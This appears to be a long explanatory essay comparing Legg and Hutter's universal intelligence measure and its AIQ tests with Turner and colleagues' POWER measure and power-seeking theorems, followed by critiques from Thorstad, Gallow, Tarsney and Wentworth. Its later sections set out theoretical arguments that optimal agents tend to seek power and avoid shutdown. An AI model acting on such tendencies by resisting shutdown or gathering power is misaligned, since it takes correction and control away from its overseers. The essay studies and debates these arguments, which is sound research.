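A policy can get a score without having an objective. The definition even covers a program that outputs the digits of √e as its actions. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would then be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". A highly intelligent system that was indifferent to rewards would therefore score no higher than an unintelligent one that behaved the same way.

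The formula also has no term for what a policy owns, so the billion-dollar objection does not apply to it. Tools or money that a policy gathers within an environment raise its score only through the rewards it later earns with them. If a high-scoring policy tends to gather resources, it must be because doing so earns reward in enough of the environments with significant weight.

### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

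Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. It depends on each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. We can't always rule out a shorter program, because we can't always tell whether a candidate will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. They think a definition should capture its concept as cleanly as possible, and that practical tests can then approximate the definition.

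Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated programs at random to avoid calculating complexity. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, every extra bit halves the program's probability, so short programs appear more often without explicit weighting. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over a large sample of these programs.

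Legg and Veness wrote the programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of each reward flipped, which gives the random agent an expected score of zero.

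The researchers tested a random agent, a program that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. Letting it search further raised its score, while the benefit of a longer memory seemed to level off. These results support part of Legg and Hutter's informal ranking, but also show that the order can depend on how long the agents have to learn.

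The test also gives some idea of how much trivial environments dominate. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols did not make very interesting environments, but programs of 20 symbols or more carried a significant share of the total weight. By 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. This partly answers Hernández-Orallo's complaint, at least for BF.

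Later work partly confirmed the results. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments and got similar scores for the simpler agents but different ones for MC-AIXI. The number of available actions also seemed to affect the results, an effect Legg and Veness had not found. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) applied AIQ to two deep reinforcement learning methods, in which neural networks learn from reward. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, but the differences were large when training was short.

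Legg and Veness discuss a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people and a Q-learning program explored small random environments with three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The result somewhat supports Legg and Hutter's guess about the human score, but it also raises doubts about how well such environments test what we normally mean by intelligence.

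The newest test in this tradition, from October 2026, drops the random environments and asks language models to continue sequences. Hernández-Orallo named it C-test ONE, after a 1998 test that graded letter sequences by their complexity. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. For each item, an automated search looks for hints, such as "chemical elements", that lead a small language model to the right continuation. A hint's score is the number of bits needed to encode it, given the sequence so far, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the small model generates. The lowest score is the item's difficulty. This measure is a version of Levin's Kt, a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that includes running time.

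The process produced 51 certified items, which Hernández-Orallo gave to twelve models. Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is expected to solve fewer than a third of items above about 190 bits, and the hardest certified item was 380 bits. The small model that graded the items was much weaker than the best models taking the test, so this method can produce problems too hard for today's systems and roughly estimate their difficulty in advance.

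However, C-test ONE does not estimate Υ, because a model's answers never change what it sees next. The model has no need to explore or to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, as the planner does on the slide. Legg and Hutter had already objected to passive tests because succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a next step, with difficulty measured by the complexity of a good solution rather than that of the game.

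## What each measure fixes, averages and maximises

POWER and universal intelligence start from the same quantity, the reward that a policy can expect to collect. That quantity depends on four things, so we can write it as

V(π, s, R, T)

where π is the policy, s the starting state, R the reward function and T the dynamics. In the five-room house with γ = 0.9, the policy "go right, then enter the workshop" is worth 8.1 if the robot starts in the corridor and the workshop pays 1 per step. A change to any of the four can change the value. If the robot tosses a coin in the hall, the value drops to 4.05. If it starts in the closet, or if the garden pays instead of the workshop, the value is 0. If the hall takes two steps to cross, the value is 7.29.

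To get a single score for a state or a policy, we have to decide what to do with everything else that V depends on. The table shows these choices for each measure, including the variant of POWER for imperfect agents.

| Score | What it holds fixed | What it averages over | What it maximises over |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Starting state and dynamics | Reward functions | Policies, separately for each reward function |
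| POWER of an imperfect agent | Starting state, dynamics, and how the agent picks a policy for each goal | Reward functions | Nothing |
| Universal intelligence | Policy | Environments, each with its own start, rewards and dynamics | Nothing |
| AIXI's score | Nothing | Environments | Policies, once for all environments |

Turner and colleagues choose the best policy for each reward function, then average the results. Legg and Hutter use the same policy in every environment. Their definition of Υ contains no maximum, and they maximise over policies only to find the highest possible score, which leads them to AIXI.

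Legg and Hutter's environments include the rewards, so each combination of starting room and reward function in the house is a different environment, which makes fifteen environments for five rooms and three reward functions.

Chess has a similar pair of scores. A chess program evaluates positions and a rating system evaluates players, so a strong player can be in a lost position.

### The same world, but with a billion dollars

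Imagine a program that simulates an economy, with one line that sets the player's opening balance. If the line says 0, the program is one environment. If it says 1,000,000,000, the program is another. Both appear in Legg and Hutter's sum:

2^(−K(poor)) V(π, poor) + 2^(−K(rich)) V(π, rich) + …

Giving the player a billion dollars at the start means running the second program instead of the first. This cannot change Υ, because the sum already includes both.

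The two terms need not have the same weight. A billion takes 30 bits to write in binary, though "ten to the ninth" is a shorter description. If the shortest program for the rich world were 10 bits longer than the one for the poor world, the rich world would have 1/1,024 of the poor world's weight, so skill at spending a fortune would count for less than skill at getting by without one.

Suppose two states of the same environment differ only in how much money the agent has. The difference between their POWER scores is the value of the extra money to an agent that would use it optimally, averaged over goals. The difference between two policies' Υ scores is the value of better behaviour, averaged over environments. This distinction is the mathematical basis of Turner's reply to MichaelA in *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*.

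Wealth matters again if we stop a policy partway through an environment and ask how much reward it will get from then on. The same policy may have much better prospects after saving a fortune than after going bankrupt. Υ does not reflect this difference because it counts reward from the first cycle.

### What it is worth to know the goal

We can see the effect of the maximum by listing every sensible policy for a robot in the corridor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are three possible goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step in one of the rooms that lock.

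| Policy | Closet pays | Workshop pays | Garden pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the closet | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Right to the workshop | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Right to the garden | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Best policy for each goal | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

POWER comes from the last row. Rescaling 8.4 in the usual way gives the corridor a POWER of 0.93 for this set of goals. A score like Υ is the average of one of the other rows, with the three columns treated as equally weighted environments. The highest such average, 3, is the counterpart of AIXI's score.

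The average of the maxima can never be lower than the maximum of the averages. To prove this, pick any policy π₀. For each reward function R, the best policy does at least as well as π₀, because π₀ is one of the candidates:

max over π of V(π, R) ≥ V(π₀, R)

Averaging both sides over R preserves the inequality. It holds whichever π₀ we picked, including the policy with the highest average, so

average over R of [max over π of V(π, R)] ≥ max over π of [average over R of V(π, R)]

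Turner and colleagues use this inequality in one of their proofs. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for almost every goal. This is true in the closet, where the robot has no choices left.

The difference between the two sides is the value of knowing the goal before acting, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. In the corridor it is 8.4 − 3 = 5.4.

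The best single policy in the table turns left, into the closet, even though the closet has a POWER of 1/3 for these goals and the hall has 2/3. A robot that will never find out which room gives the reward gains nothing from having two rooms to choose between, and the closet is one step closer.

This changes if the robot can learn in time which room holds the reward. Legg and Hutter's policies respond to observations, so suppose a sign in the hall identifies that room. The policy "go right, read the sign, and enter that room if you can" earns 0, 8.1 and 8.1, an average of 5.4, and now turning right is better. If the sign is in the corridor instead, a single policy can follow it to any of the three rooms and average 8.4. How far a single policy falls short of the average in the last row therefore depends on whether the robot learns the goal before it has to commit to a route.

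Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes has the same structure. In the ordinary version, a player who always says yes wins $200. In the other version, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. The best player refuses that note and wins $190, while a player who always says yes wins $120 and dies. Someone who knew which version they were playing could get the best result in both. But the first twelve rounds are the same, so a single policy has to give the same thirteenth answer in both versions.

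At that point, saying yes gains $10 in the ordinary game and loses $70 in the deadly one. If only the money counts, yes is the better answer whenever the ordinary game weighs more than seven times as much as the deadly one. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so if the rule about shooting adds three bits to the program, the ordinary game weighs eight times as much and yes is better. AIXI faces the same limit. A team of specialists, each built for one environment, would do at least as well in every environment and better in some.

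### When the agent can't find the best policy

In their variant of POWER for imperfect agents, Turner and colleagues still assume that the agent knows its goal, but not that it finds the best way to pursue it. They describe an agent by a function, *pol*, that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For γ below 1, the POWER of a state for that agent is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = average of (1 − γ) V(pol(R), s′, R)

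where s′ is the state that the agent reaches with its first action. The average covers the reward functions R, the agent's possible first actions and the states they may lead to. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example is a world with five end states. From the start, half of the actions lead to a room on the left and half to a room on the right. In the left room, half of the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. In the right room, one action leads to end state 3, one leads to end state 4, and the rest lead to end state 5. There are 10^(10^10) actions, a number with ten billion zeros. An agent that had tried a billion actions per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27 of them, so it would almost certainly not have found the actions that lead to end states 3 and 4.

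Suppose the reward in each end state is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and only the reward in the agent's final state counts. As before, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives the following scores.

| What the agent can find | From the start | From the left room | From the right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| End states 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
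| End states 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly informed agent in the second row has more power in the left room, where it has two options, than in the right room, where it has one. The optimal agent has more power in the right room. An agent that discovers just one of the hidden actions has the same power in both. So which room gives more power depends on the agent, even though the dynamics and the distribution of goals stay the same.

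The partly informed agent can find three end states, and each is equally likely to be the best of the three, so it goes left two times out of three. The optimal agent goes right three times out of five. Someone who used standard POWER to predict the partly informed agent's choices would wrongly expect it to favour the room on the right.

The table also shows two ways to gain power. An agent can move to a better state, or it can stay at the start and learn. Discovering both hidden actions raises its score there from 3/4 to 5/6. Turner and colleagues make the same distinction between improving pol and seeking power within the environment.

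A planning agent can also do worse than the random agent. If it misread its goals and always chose the worse of the two end states on the left, it would average 1/3 there.

A single policy that sees no reward until it reaches an end state it can't leave will average 1/2 whichever end state it reaches, because each has an average reward of 1/2. More intelligence can't improve on this. Even AIXI would average 1/2 across these goals if they had equal weight and it had no earlier clue about the rewards. The optimal agent averages 5/6, and the whole difference of 1/3 comes from knowing the goal in advance.

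Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use one of the measures of human power that rely on a model of how people actually behave. If C(s, g) is the chance that a person pursuing goal g from state s would attain it, the person's power is

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ sets how much reliable success counts compared with a moderate chance at many goals. If reaching each end state is a separate goal, a partly informed person has 1 bit of power on the left and 0 on the right. A person who can find everything has 1 bit on the left and 1.58 on the right, so the order of the two sides reverses, as before.

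With ζ = 2, a person who acts at random scores −1 bit in the left room, where each outcome has a chance of 1/2, and almost exactly 0 in the right room, where nearly every action leads to end state 5. The person's goals have no influence in either room, but the right room scores higher because an exponent above 1 gives more weight to reliable outcomes, even those the person did nothing to choose. With ζ = 1, both rooms score 0.

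Ruiz-Serra and colleagues detect a lack of influence with a separate quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It is zero for anyone who acts the same way whatever the goal. But high goal revelation does not mean success. If somebody scrambled a person's controls so that each goal reliably led to a different wrong outcome, an observer who knew about the scrambling could still work out the goal, even though the person would never attain it.

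### An algorithm about as intelligent as a human

Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) explained the need for a measure like this in a talk on the site. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Turner said your average optimal value is probably still high, because some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone who saw it, and an optimal policy would begin with those twitches. Commenters disagreed about how likely this is, but if such twitches exist, they count towards your POWER whether or not you could ever discover them.

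Turner proposed measuring how well *you* could achieve many goals, rather than how well someone could in your place. We would treat a person as a learning algorithm that takes a history and a goal and produces a policy, and average the algorithm's results over many goals. Most people facing the soldiers would have little power by this measure.

Ben Pace asked how to tell which policies an agent can find. Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, "with respect to the Legg-Hutter metric" or some more common-sense notion. Giving the algorithm many different reward functions would be a good way to quantify its power, Turner suggested. Limits on its history or search time could represent human limits, but Turner did not yet have a clean answer.

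The suggestion uses Υ to help choose the algorithm, then uses the average over goals to score the situation the algorithm is in. But an Υ score doesn't determine the algorithm's power in any particular place. Suppose the two hidden actions in the world with five end states follow no pattern. A program for that world must contain both, which takes about 66 billion bits, so the world's weight in Υ is around 2 to the power of minus 66 billion. Two agents could behave identically everywhere else and differ only in whether they know the hidden actions. Their Υ scores would be practically equal, but one would have more power on the left and the other more on the right.

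If the hidden actions followed a simple rule, such as being the first and last in the list, the program could be short. An agent that tried simple possibilities first might then find those actions quickly. So universal intelligence is more likely to help an agent find simple routes to power than arbitrary ones.

Daniel Filan had a different objection, that a program which has finished learning to play an Atari game has no obvious place to insert a new goal. If we changed the reward function, the program would play exactly as before, so its pol function would be constant, like the random agent's. Turner agreed that this would be a real problem for computing the measure on an actual system, but defended the measure as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power. A language model that accepts instructions suits the measure better than the Atari player does, because users can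 give it a new goal in words.

### Where the agent can undo its mistakes

Rob Miles asked how power, defined this way, can ever change. If you are in a box and can think of a good plan for getting out, you already seem to have the power you would have outside. Turner called this the big issue with using optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to gain power on average. It notices a gain when something surprises it, such as being let out of a box it thought it couldn't escape.

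For optimal agents, a result in the POWER paper shows how much of the outside world's power an agent in the box already has. Suppose it can certainly move from the box, s′, to the outside, s, in one step. It can always begin with that step and then do whatever is best from outside. If all rewards lie between b and c, the worst that can happen on the way is that the first reward is b. That reward has a share 1 − γ of the total weight, so

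POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s)

Rearranging gives

POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b) ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

The last step uses the fact that POWER can't exceed c. If the agent can also get from s to s′ with certainty in one step, the same argument works in the other direction, so the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This bound goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

The tethered state and the state it can visit are such a pair. The hall and the closet are not, because the closet locks. The table gives the difference in POWER for both pairs, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

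| γ | Tethered state and its neighbour | Upper bound for that pair | Hall and closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.167 |

Repeating the argument along a longer route shows that if the agent can certainly get from one state to another in k steps, the second has at most (c − b)(1 − γ^k) more POWER than the first. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and a move lowers the agent's POWER by 0.2, the agent has no certain way back in 22 steps or fewer.

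The bound also suggests a conclusion about learning, though this is an inference and not one of Turner and colleagues' theorems. Trial and error is safe where an agent can quickly undo its mistakes. The states there are close together in the bound's sense, so a patient agent has almost the same POWER in all of them and little to gain by moving to a more powerful one. If a patient agent faces large differences in POWER, the way back from some states must be long, uncertain or missing. An agent that has to try an action to find out what it does may then get only one attempt.

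The converse is false. Entering the workshop and entering the garden are both irreversible, but the two rooms have the same POWER when rewards are independent and uniform. A robot that picks the wrong room loses reward, but it loses no more POWER than it would have by picking the right one.

In the AXRP interview, Turner described a related difficulty for agents that are supposed to avoid side effects. If an agent can wait without harm, people can correct it and give it the right goal later. But if it has to make an irreversible choice quickly, and the right choice depends on what people want, methods that don't give the agent that information will have a lot of trouble. The agent is then like the robot that has to turn left or right before it can read a sign.

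Reversibility also matters for tests of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) discuss *ergodic* environments, in which an agent can reach any possible observation from any state and so can recover from a bad decision. Legg and Hutter list these among the environments where AIXI converges to optimal performance. They suit measuring how well a policy learns, since one early mistake can't ruin the result. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider requiring every environment to be ergodic a strong limitation, because they want a test to be as general as possible.

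*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes a less demanding requirement. The environments in a test should not lead to dead ends where nothing the agent does can change its rewards, but the agent need not be able to return to every earlier state. A test that followed this rule would exclude traps like the closet, which creates the difference in POWER between left and right in the house.

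Υ covers environments where a policy can recover from mistakes and environments where it can't, so a high-scoring policy gets some of its score from each kind.

The bound also depends on the agent being able to find the way back. Suppose two rooms are connected in both directions, but only one of 10^(10^10) actions leads from the first to the second. A patient optimal agent has almost the same power in both rooms. An agent that doesn't know this action is stuck in the first room and may have much less power there.

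## When most goals favour moving to high-power states

POWER measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over goals, but not whether the agent would go there. To study that choice, Turner and colleagues define an action's *optimality probability* as the probability that it is optimal when the goal is drawn from a given distribution. Their theorems give conditions under which the action that leads to more POWER is also optimal for most goals, where "most" is again defined by counting relabellings and can mean an even split.

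### Swapping rewards at a fork

The simplest theorem requires two branches that match step by step. The five-room house doesn't have them, because the robot reaches the closet in one step but needs two to reach the workshop or the garden. Suppose we add a porch in front of the closet. From the corridor, the robot can now go left through the porch to the closet, or right through the hall to the workshop or the garden. It can't stay in the porch or the hall, and the closet, workshop and garden still lock behind it.

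Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step in the closet, 0.6 in the garden, 0.2 in the workshop and 0 in the other rooms. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 8.1 and going right 4.86, so the goal favours going left. If we swap the closet's reward with the workshop's, and the porch's with the hall's, going right is worth 8.1 and going left 1.62.

The same swap works for every goal that favours left, as it did with the dead end and the open state. After the swap, the route to the workshop gives exactly the reward that the route to the closet gave before, and the route to the closet gives less, so every goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The reverse is not true, because if only the garden gives a reward, the swap changes nothing and right is still best.

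Suppose a goal has a reward in just one of the six rooms. Left is optimal if the reward is in the porch or the closet, and right is optimal if it is in the hall, the workshop or the garden. A reward in the corridor doesn't affect the choice, because the robot can't come back for it. Right is therefore better for three of the six goals, and left for two.

Suppose an agent at a fork must choose between two branches, one of which contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour the larger branch at every discount rate, provided the agent can enter each branch only by choosing it at the fork. If the agent also can't return to the fork from the smaller branch, the larger branch leads to at least as much POWER for most goals. Their example is a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal policies tend not to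 break it straight away.

### Where a patient agent ends up

Branches rarely match so exactly. But an agent's average reward in the long run depends only on the share of time it spends in each state once it has settled into a pattern, so an agent that cares only about this average is indifferent to the route it took there. Each such pattern is a *long-run option*. The house has three, with or without the porch: the closet, the workshop and the garden.

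The long-run theorem compares two sets of these options. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the remaining options (ignoring options that are never the single best choice for any goal). Then, for most goals, it is optimal to end up in the set that contains the copy. In the house, the workshop and the garden together contain a copy of the closet, so a patient robot turns right for two thirds of goals if the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

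*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies this reasoning to a position in tic-tac-toe, with random rewards for the final boards instead of a reward for winning. Five moves end the game at once. A sixth continues the game and can lead to any of five other endings. Each of the ten endings is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is optimal for 50% of goals and each of the other moves for 10%.

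A corollary deals with shutdown. If an agent can stay forever in each of at least two states, most goals make it optimal to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. With three or more such states, the goals that favour ending up elsewhere can form a strict majority. If shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, it must never enter shutdown if it is to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single dead end, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run options. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

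This result requires that the environment is finite, that the agent sees all of it and maximises its average reward exactly, and that shutdown is a single state. The theorem covers only the limit where γ = 1. POWER changes continuously near that limit, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding step for optimality probability to future work.

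The theorem also applies only to where agents end up, not to the route they take. A robot may tend not to stand idle in the middle of a room and still walk through it often. Shutdown is different because an agent can't pass through it on the way to another state.

### A detour that most goals avoid

Optimal policies do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform and γ = 1, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, and the other for 2/3.

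This can happen in a house with the same numbers. One door leads from the corridor straight to the hall, where the robot can go on to the workshop or the garden as before, and another leads to a lounge. The robot can stay in the lounge forever or walk on to the hall. The lounge therefore gives it three places to settle and a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, compared with two places and a POWER of 2/3 for the hall.

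If the lounge has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time, the robot should go there. Otherwise the lounge is a detour. Suppose the workshop gives a reward of 0.9 and the lounge 0.5. Both routes can end in the workshop, but a robot that goes through the lounge gets there one step later and loses 0.4. This loss matters little to a patient agent, but even a tiny loss makes an action suboptimal.

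POWER depends on the size of gains, whereas optimality probability depends only on how many goals favour each action. When the lounge is the best room, it beats the next best by an average of 1/4 at every step. When it isn't, passing through it causes a single small loss that vanishes from the long-run average. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues describe POWER in terms of mean optimal value and optimality probability as closer to a median.

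This doesn't contradict the long-run theorem, because both doors lead to the workshop and the garden. If the robot had to choose between separate sets of rooms, and one set contained a copy of the other, most goals would favour the side with more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

Impatience can have a similar effect even at a real fork. An example is the original house, without the porch, with γ set to 0.5 and rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 assigned to the five rooms in some order. The hall has more POWER than the closet in 80 of the 120 possible orders, but turning left is optimal in 70. Going right means spending time in two rooms instead of one, and an impatient robot loses a lot of discounted reward if the hall's reward is 0. Turner's companion post describes a comparable environment where rewards tend to be high.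 A dead end is optimal for about 91% of goals there, although the alternative leaves the agent a further choice.

Agents that seek POWER at a fork don't necessarily keep it. Every route through the original house ends in a locked room with a POWER of 1/2. Turner compares this to consumers earning money to spend it.

### Many goals, each with its own policy

The theorems cover many goals, each with its own optimal policy. If the reward could be in the closet, the workshop or the garden, there are three optimal policies, one for each goal, and two of them turn right. But none of the three is intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, because each always goes to its own location, whatever reward it gets there.

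A universal intelligence score belongs to a single policy, so we need to distinguish two claims:

- For most goals R, the policy that is optimal for R turns right.
- A policy with a high average score over all goals turns right.

The theorems prove claims like the first, which does not imply the second. In the original house, the first holds but the second doesn't, because a robot that can't find out which room gives reward does best on average by turning left.

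The two claims can be combined if a policy can discover its goal in time and then acts almost optimally. Such a policy would turn right under most goals, but would still turn left whenever the closet yielded more reward.

### Decision rules that can change targets

Real agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and ask what happens when we relabel the setting.

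Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A goal assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and the decision rule picks the outcome with the highest number. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry makes the rule pick the cherry, and swapping those for death and the apple makes it pick the apple. Each goal that leads to death therefore produces two that lead to fruit, and no two goals that lead to death produce the same one. The three numbers can be assigned in six ways, of which two lead to death and four to fruit.

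A rule is *retargetable* from death to fruit if some fixed swap turns every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit. If n swaps do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour fruit as favour death. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any two sets of outcomes.

The proof doesn't require the rule to be good at achieving a goal. A rule that picks the lowest number is just as retargetable as one that picks the highest. So is a rule with a setting from 1 to 6 that kills Pac-Man if the setting is 1 and saves him otherwise. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random chooses fruit two thirds of the time. The exception is a rule that chooses death whatever the setting.

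Whether most settings keep the player alive also depends on what the rule rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions at the start. Suppose the player will die unless the first action is to climb down the ladder. If a rule assigns rewards to actions and takes the best one, four times as many settings lead to a fatal action as lead to climbing down. But if a rule assigns rewards to the screens that might appear 1,000 steps later, most settings make it climb down, because a living player can reach far more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second sort of rule more useful and more worrying.

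They speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. Their main example is DQN, an algorithm that doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns, so changing them can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores further might find a sword outside the room, and we could then make it leave by swapping the rewards for a key and the sword. More generally, people want learning algorithms that they can train for many different tasks, and this flexibility is a form of retargetability.

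We can test the idea on universal intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli's decision rule is usually a training process that takes a reward function and produces a policy. Legg and Hutter's policies learn while acting, so we can treat a policy much like a decision rule by changing the rewards in its environment and observing what it does.

If a sign in the corridor shows which room gives the reward, swapping the rewards for the closet and the workshop changes the sign, and so changes which way the best policy turns. A high score then requires retargetability, because a policy that ignored the sign would get less reward. Without the sign, the best single policy always goes left, so it is no more retargetable than the rule that always chooses death.

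A policy can also fail to retarget in an environment with very little weight while barely lowering its score. Retargetability doesn't imply intelligence either, since the version of AIXI that minimises reward would also respond to the sign, by avoiding the room named on it.

Intelligence and retargetability overlap where the agent can learn about rewards before it has to commit and the environment has enough weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. Even there, Turner and Tadepalli's results may not apply directly. They don't yet see how to use their main theorem in partially observable environments with infinitely many states, and Legg and Hutter's measure includes many of those.

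### Useful but not worth pursuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will use similar means. He proposed that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help with a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Thorstad (2026) and Gallow (in *Instrumental Convergence?*) reject this inference. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what pursuing it would require, what the risks and alternatives are, and how useful it would be to have.

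The lounge is a mathematical example of this. It has more POWER than the hall, but for two thirds of goals it isn't worth the trip. To argue from POWER alone that agents would go there would be to make the mistake that Thorstad and Gallow describe.

This mistake doesn't affect the theorems about optimal actions, because the value of an action already includes the downsides of getting to a state. But it includes only the downsides in the model. If an agent objects to stealing, the reward function has to give a low reward to states where the agent has stolen something. The relabellings then move that low reward to other states, including ones where the agent has stolen nothing.

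Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power as such. Such a dislike would prevent us from being certain that an agent would take any particular action. But Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about the agent, we would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Power-seeking might therefore still be more likely than not. This reply depends on our knowing nothing about the agent, but we usually know something about the agents we build.

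### What relabelled goals can tell us

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that an agent acts on its own goals, not on relabelled versions of them. Suppose an agent can shut itself down, go left or go right. It values shutdown at 3, each of the two useful states on the left at 2, and each of the two on the right at 1, so it will shut itself down. Most relabellings of these values would make it do something else, but this doesn't mean it could easily have had those values.

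Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. Thorstad gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping these values would produce somebody who wanted to rob her, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad is not that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates far more relabellings that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

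Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, but suspect that even careful designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The concern is fair, but their theorems don't show how hard it is. We could judge this from the number of bad relabellings only if training were about as likely to produce one relabelling as another. Thorstad is right that we need some account of training before we can turn these counts into probabilities. But Thorstad's examples don't show that training will go well, because raising a person is not much like training an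 AI system.

Thorstad's *Dreamland* example is another objection to the counting. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each of these states the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the only alternatives are the closet, the workshop and the garden, then with independent rewards Dreamland contains the best state for 100 out of 103 goals. The theorems now predict that most agents will choose to enter Dreamland.

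Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems could reply in two ways. They could accept the prediction, but then we could avoid the danger simply by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

The second reply seems right, and it reveals a weakness in the model, because the count depends on how finely somebody has divided up the world. John Wentworth made a related criticism in a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and Turner agreed with it. The model treats the whole world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to talk about resources or about several agents competing for them. Wentworth suggested looking for features of the world that would make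 many agents want the same things. In a real-time strategy game, for example, units and buildings come and go, but making any of them uses up resources. In the long run, what a player can do depends mostly on a few resource counts, so players with very different plans will compete for the same resources. Adding more dreams would not change this kind of explanation.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the debate about catastrophic risk is about agents seeking permanent control over humanity. An agent could seek POWER in order to benefit people, save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

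Tarsney likewise points out that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.
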